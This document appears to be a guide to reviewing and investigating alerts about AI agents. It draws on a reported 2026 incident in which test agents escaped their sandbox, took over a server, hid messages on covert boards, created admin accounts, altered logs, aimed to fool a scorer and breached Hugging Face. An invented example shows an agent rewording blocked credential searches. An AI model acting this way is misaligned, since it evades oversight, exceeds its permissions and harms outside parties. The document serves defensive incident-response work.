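- how many alerts occur close together on the same computer or account
- how many different rules those alerts involve
- how rare the type of alert is
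- whether it occurs at irregular intervals

Across eight datasets, the combined score averaged an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for severity alone. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen real alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one. In a queue with 400 false alarms, an average of 32 would rank ahead of a real alert, instead of 112. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each would reach the real alert after 2 hours and 40 minutes instead of more than 9 hours.

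The datasets came from one company network and four security testbeds, so the result may not hold for agent sessions. The scoring can also lower the rank of real alerts. If an agent uploads customer records to the wrong account at 2:00 every night, the alert is neither rare nor irregular, so two of the five features would lower its rank.

Some evidence from medicine supports removing useless alerts altogether. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after a hospital removed irrelevant drug alerts. Grouping repeated alerts is less drastic, but one wrong dismissal can close the whole group. In Ancker and colleagues' own data, clinicians who had overridden a reminder once later overrode 88% of its repeats. A group of agent alerts should reopen if the target, the destination or the amount of data changes.

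### Keeping reviewers attentive

Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too many agent pull requests, though they didn't test this. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests moving people between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and without it. Breaks are a sensible precaution given the decline during Anthropic's sessions, but the experiment didn't test whether a break restores attention. Newcomers don't know which odd-looking activity is normal, so rotating people within a team that knows the systems is safer than bringing in outsiders.

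Planted test alerts check whether reviewers catch known problems. They also make cases that look like real incidents more common. If 2% of a day's 60 alerts are real, the reviewer sees about one real alert, and adding three planted cases raises the share that deserves action to almost 7%. However, reviewers may learn to recognise the tests, or dismiss a real incident as a test. A team should model its tests on past incidents, change them often, and store the labels where reviewers can't see them. The tests should also be unable to run anything harmful. Anthropic took this precaution by changing only the displayed text.

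Feedback on outcomes addresses the lack of reward for careful reading. After each investigation, the reviewers who saw the original alert should learn what it turned out to be, even if they wrongly closed it. The junior doctors' experience suggests that the effect of one lesson wears off, so feedback has to be regular. Feedback can also mislead, because a team mostly learns the outcomes of alerts that somebody investigated. If reviewers hear only about their false alarms, they may become too willing to close alerts. Some feedback should therefore come from a second review of randomly chosen closed alerts.

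### Measuring fatigue

A team can look for fatigue in its own review records, but each measure also has an innocent explanation.

| Measure | Possible sign of fatigue | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Active time per alert | It falls during a shift for alerts of the same type | The reviewer has learned to recognise a common case |
| Closure without opening evidence | It becomes more common late in the shift | The summary already contains enough |
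| Detection of planted cases | It is lower late in the shift | The later cases were harder |
| Second review of closed alerts | The second reviewer reopens more of them | The policy is vague |
| Long runs of the same decision | They occur across unrelated alerts | One faulty rule keeps firing |
| Broad allow rules | Their number rises after busy weeks | A team has started using a new tool |

Time per alert should cover only the minutes between opening an alert and deciding on it, because a longer wait can be mistaken for a more thorough review. In the pull request study, the median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while comments became fewer. The pull requests had probably spent longer in a queue.

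It is a clearer warning sign when a reviewer closes alerts without opening the evidence, though a team can detect this only if the review software logs which records each reviewer opened. A reviewer can also open a record without understanding it, so the team should occasionally ask for a one-sentence reason for closing an alert and check it against the evidence.

Planted cases are the best of these measures because the team knows the right answer, but it needs many of them. If a reviewer catches 17 of 20, the true catch rate could be from about 62% to 97%. To reliably detect a fall in the catch rate from 80% early in shifts to 60% late in them, a team needs about 80 planted cases in each period. At three per working day, that takes more than ten weeks. A small team should therefore pool its reviewers' results and use them to adjust the length of shifts and the number of alerts. If managers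 use the results to rank individuals instead, reviewers have a reason to open every record without reading it.

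## Investigating an alert from the record

Reviewers can close most alerts within a few minutes. The rest need an investigation to establish what the agent did, whether anyone asked for it, whom it affected and whether the harm is continuing. The procedure is close to ordinary incident response:

1. Copy the records somewhere the agent can't reach, and suspend their deletion.
2. Limit the agent's access, including any accounts, keys or scheduled jobs it created.
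3. Build a timeline of requests, attempts, decisions and results.
4. Compare the important actions with what the user asked for.
5. Check the results at the system that received them.
6. Search for other sessions with the same behaviour.
7. Decide whether the behaviour was expected, a benign mistake or something to escalate.
8. Notify the people and organisations affected.
9. Correct the rule, permission or instruction that allowed the problem, and test the correction.

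The first two steps can conflict. If an agent is still sending customer data to a stranger, somebody should cut its access at once, even if that loses a few log entries. If nothing is in progress, it's better to copy the records first, because restarting an agent can delete some of them.

An attack in July 2026 provides an unusually detailed test of this procedure. During an internal test of hacking skill called ExploitGym, OpenAI's agents got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report in August. Researchers who spent six days at OpenAI published a separate account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). (METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models.)

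### Preserving records and limiting access

In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems from the Forensic Analysis of OpenClaw*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) studied the evidence left behind by OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run commands, send email and control a browser. They had it perform a series of actions and compared the disk before and after each one to find which files had changed.

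OpenClaw's session transcripts, which contain the conversation and the tool calls, are fairly durable, since deleting a session only renames its transcript. But when the program starts, it deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours, so an administrator who restarts the agent on Monday to look into a problem from Friday may erase Friday's logs. The register of sub-agents can lose an entry within about an hour. An investigator should copy OpenClaw's main folder and its separate log folder before doing anything else.

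Ending the session may not stop the agent, because OpenClaw can also run scheduled jobs. The agent may also have created other ways to get access. On July 5, OpenAI revoked its agents' credentials after the agents had taken over an internal server that supplied software packages. Two weeks later, agents in another test used key material that earlier agents had left in shared storage to regain administrator access to the rebuilt server. Responders then removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. An investigator should therefore list everything the agent created or could have copied, and revoke or replace all of it.

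OpenAI preserved the first server's storage before rebuilding it. That is probably why OpenAI could date the earliest known file that agents wrote there to April 20, more than two months before the first security alert in its report.

### Matching calls, results and requests

SecureAuth's *Investigate agent activity*, a manual for a commercial audit product, recommends finding the relevant calls by starting with the affected system and then narrowing the search by agent, person and type of action. It warns against attributing a call by the field that names the actor, because that field always contains the agent. An alert based on it would name Claude Code and leave out the person whose access the agent used.

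The investigator next pairs each call with its result. OpenClaw records the two separately under a shared identifier, and the result shows whether there was an error. For shell commands, it may also include the duration and the exit code (a number that shows whether the command succeeded). The runtime logs use the same identifiers, so the investigator can check them against the transcript, but only while the logs still exist. According to Gruber and Hilgert, a call that appears in the logs but not in the transcript may mean somebody tampered with the transcript.

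Tracing a call back to a person's request can be harder. In an OpenClaw sub-agent's transcript, a message labelled as the user's may have come from the parent agent. In the Hugging Face attack, agents also took instructions from agents they were never supposed to communicate with. METR sampled 30 runs and found that 9 had received assignments originating from a single coordinating agent. An investigator who checked only the most recent instruction would conclude that those agents had followed their instructions.

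Gruber and Hilgert suggest classifying each action by how far the user asked for it:

- The user directly instructed it.
- The agent derived it from an ambiguous instruction.
- The agent initiated it.
- The evidence doesn't settle the question.

The last category is necessary because some of the evidence no longer exists. OpenClaw doesn't store the exact text the model received when it chose an action. The memory and settings files that contributed to that text may have changed since, possibly through user edits that the transcript doesn't record. Some model providers return only a summary of the model's reasoning, and even the full reasoning may omit what influenced the choice.

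Running the request again won't fill these gaps. When Gruber and Hilgert asked OpenClaw for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of periodic tasks. An agent's good behavior on a second run is therefore very little evidence of how it behaved on the first.

Investigators can have a model's full reasoning and still be unsure of its motive. OpenAI concluded that its agents were looking online for solutions to their test, and describes the Hugging Face attack as an attempt to find or steal those solutions. METR also read the agents' reasoning, but concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the solutions better would do little to stop agents that were trying to fool the scorer.

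### AI-assisted triage

OpenAI says it uses an AI agent to triage some alerts about Codex. The agent inspects Codex's logs and passes its analysis to the security team, which reviews it to distinguish three outcomes. OpenAI doesn't define these outcomes in detail, so the findings and next steps below are suggestions.

| Outcome | Typical finding | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Expected behaviour | The user asked for the action and had the authority to do so | Close the alert, and adjust the rule if it keeps firing |
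| Benign mistake | The agent went beyond the request but did no lasting harm | Undo the change, tell the user and narrow the permission |
| Escalation | Serious harm, data sent to an outsider, or persistent attempts to get round a control | Limit access and continue the investigation |

If nobody can tell whether the user asked for a serious action, the case should stay escalated until someone finds better evidence.

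OpenAI gives no figures for how often its triage agent is right. The Hugging Face attack provides some evidence that AI can help, though it comes from the victim's own account. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI with much of both the detection and analysis. SecurityBrief UK reports that the company uses a language model to sort its security data and found the intrusion by correlating the resulting signals. Hugging Face then ran analysis agents over more than 17,000 recorded events to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys.

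Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the safety guardrails of leading models blocked Hugging Face's analysis of the breach, so the company switched to a model called GLM. METR's researchers ran into similar filters until OpenAI turned them off. A security team should check in advance that its chosen model will analyze the records of an attack.

METR's experience also shows how AI analysis can go wrong. Its researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Three people couldn't read them all in six days, so the researchers relied on AI analysts and used roughly $400,000 of API credits, about $300 per transcript. One analyst missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The analysts also tended to adopt the reviewed agent's point of view. In one case,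 an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change under an innocent description, and the analyst didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found no case of an analyst lying, but isn't confident it would have noticed one. Using a model from another developer would reduce this risk, though that model could still make ordinary mistakes.

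METR's checks are a good model for smaller teams. To find out how complete its transcripts were, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them and tested its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. A security team could require its triage agent to cite the records behind each conclusion, and have a person read a sample of those records.

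### What blocked attempts add

An agent's response to a block can help an investigator distinguish intent from confusion. An agent that asks the user for help or chooses a narrower action probably misunderstood the limit. One that rewords the command and tries the same target again is more likely to be working around it. Repeated attempts strengthen that inference, but they can also mean the block came with a poor explanation.

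A blocked or failed attempt may also be the first sign of trouble. On July 6, OpenAI's agents made three requests for outside addresses through the rebuilt package server, and all three failed. Agents reached the internet about 35 hours later, and the attack on Hugging Face began on July 11. OpenAI lists the failures in its reconstructed timeline but doesn't mention any alert about them.

The server had answered those requests with a generic bad-request error. A search limited to actions that a policy had blocked would probably miss them, so the search should include ordinary errors. But errors are common on a server that many automated jobs share, and these three look important now because we know what followed.

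The earlier estimate for Claude Code's auto mode was that about 98% of blocks were false alarms, so a block alone doesn't show that the agent did anything wrong.

Logs of blocked actions also can't show how much damage an agent did, since a blocked action usually changes nothing. One exception came on May 8, when an OpenAI agent failed to reach the internet through the package server but left a file there. Other agents later used files on that server to leave one another messages, with the credentials OpenAI had given them for installing software. In July, they set up another message board that required only the ordinary permissions for installing packages. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files on it within a week. The agents organised the attack through this traffic, almost none of which would have appeared in a log of blocked actions.

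For an investigator, then, the most useful thing about a block is often the allowed action that came next.

### A blocked search and an administrator's key

In this invented example, M. Farah tells an agent, "Find out why last night's invoice run failed, and fix it." An alert later flags the session because the agent used an administrator's key.

| Time | Attempt | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
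| 9:05 | Read the failed job's log | Allowed | The job's login has expired |
| 9:07 | Search Farah's personal folder for credentials | Blocked | Did not run |
| 9:08 | Search the same folder with a reworded command | Blocked | Did not run |
| 9:10 | Read the team's deployment notes | Allowed | The notes contain an administrator's key |
| 9:11 | Open the invoice store with that key | Allowed | Success |
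| 9:14 | Run the job again | Allowed | Success |

Without the two blocked searches, the session looks fairly ordinary. The agent found an expired login, checked the team's notes, used the key it found there and fixed the job. A reviewer could reasonably call this expected behaviour.

With them, it looks as though the agent had been looking for a credential from the start. It kept looking after being blocked twice, and got one from a place that no rule covered. The reviewer now has good reason to ask whether anyone meant the agent to use that key.

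The team can't answer that question from the blocks. Suppose staff are told in the deployment notes to use the key whenever the login expires, and the invoice store's own log shows that the agent opened only the 40 invoices in the failed run. Then using the key was expected, and the searches were at worst a benign mistake. The team should still replace the administrator's key with one that has narrower access.

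Suppose instead that, according to the notes, the key is only for emergencies, and the store's log shows that the agent opened 2,300 invoices. The investigator now needs to escalate the case, because the agent read the records of customers who had nothing to do with the failed run. The six rows are the same in both versions and only the notes and the store's log differ, so an investigator who skipped either source could easily choose the wrong outcome.

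The search for similar sessions should start from the deployment notes, since any agent that read them could have found the key. A search for sessions where an agent was blocked while looking for credentials would miss an agent that opened the notes first.

In METR's investigation, the choice of search strongly affected which transcripts were found. OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, selected by looking for signs of known steps in the intrusion. A later search for one piece of text associated with the message board returned 1,196. The two sets overlapped and contained about 1,300 transcripts in total, so the first search missed about 1,000 and the second missed roughly 100.

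### OpenAI's warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Alert at OpenAI | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | A team saw an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access | None reported | No escalation reported |
| June 27 | Agents scanned part of the internal network | Yes | Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
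| July 5 | The package server had failed the night before | Yes | Responders found that agents had taken it over, then rebuilt it |
| July 8 | Agents reached the internet from the rebuilt environment | None reported | None reported |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | None reported | None; Hugging Face cut off their access |
| July 19 | Agents made unusual calls to OpenAI's identity systems | Yes | Responders stopped the test and, on July 20, found the link to Hugging Face |

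Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure both to notice warnings and to act on them. The failure on June 27 was clearly a failure to act. The monitoring tool raised an alert, and the responders correctly identified the test and found that agents were using the package server as a message board and a route into the network. But the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

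OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. Perhaps hacking seemed like expected behaviour in a hacking test. It would have been better to compare the action with the request. Each agent's instructions were to attack its assigned target through one specified weakness, so taking over a company server was outside the task.

The investigation on July 5 went better in some respects. OpenAI took the server offline, preserved its storage, blocked the weakness and reported it to the server's developer the next day. But it resumed hacking tests on July 7, when the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. Responders had found the board on June 27, but the news evidently hadn't reached everyone who needed it. The repair closed one route, and agents found another within about a day of the restart. OpenAI might have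 kept the tests paused for longer if it had investigated what the agents were trying to do as well as how they did it.

Hugging Face was much quicker. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company as saying the intruder was inside its systems for roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions from the agent's logs on a code sandbox. It disclosed the attack on July 16, three days after it ended. It also reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

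OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. For the next three days, neither company knew that OpenAI's test agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI could have searched its network records for test agents that had contacted Hugging Face. That is easier to suggest in hindsight, since AI researchers have many legitimate reasons to use the site.

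On July 20, the two companies compared evidence and connected the attack to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. OpenAI made the connection about nine days after the attack began and 23 days after the June 27 alert. It notified Hugging Face the same day it had the evidence and the public a day later.

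This account of the alerts depends almost entirely on OpenAI. METR examined the agents' behaviour, but its agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's detection and response. The two also differ on the integrity of the evidence. METR found altered tool output in at least 96 transcripts, while OpenAI reports that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately saw. The alterations METR found were small tests, so they probably don't change the overall account. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. That would be especially useful for the decision on June 27, which nobody outside OpenAI appears to have examined.

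### Notifying others and correcting the rule

A useful notification includes details the recipient can check, such as times, account names, server names and a safe way to identify the credentials involved. A general warning about suspicious activity probably wouldn't have connected the two investigations. The investigator shouldn't wait for a full explanation before sending the notification. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced before it knew how the agents had obtained them.

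Somebody within the company also needs the authority to stop the agent. On July 19, the alert came at 12:03 UTC and responders began stopping the test at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets from one of OpenAI's internal stores and gained full control of a server.

OpenAI now aims for its new monitors, which read the models' reasoning and actions, to notify staff within 30 minutes. It expects staff to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under those limits, the test on July 19 would have stopped by about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents took the secrets. The rule might have made an even bigger difference on June 27, because the responders had already confirmed that the activity was real.

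Some harmless work will stop as a result. A research test may lose a few hours, which seems acceptable. A company whose agents answer customers or process payments would need a narrower rule, such as removing the agent's access to one system during the investigation.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company developed these monitors with the incident in mind and reports no false-alarm rate for them. An earlier alert also helps only if someone acts on it.

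A team can test a new rule by running it over the preserved records of the incident to find the first action that would have raised an alert, and then over the records of an ordinary month to count the false alarms. A rule that catches the incident on its first day but would also have raised 5,000 alerts in the ordinary month is too broad. The team should also try the rule on variations of the incident, because an agent blocked from one method may look for another.
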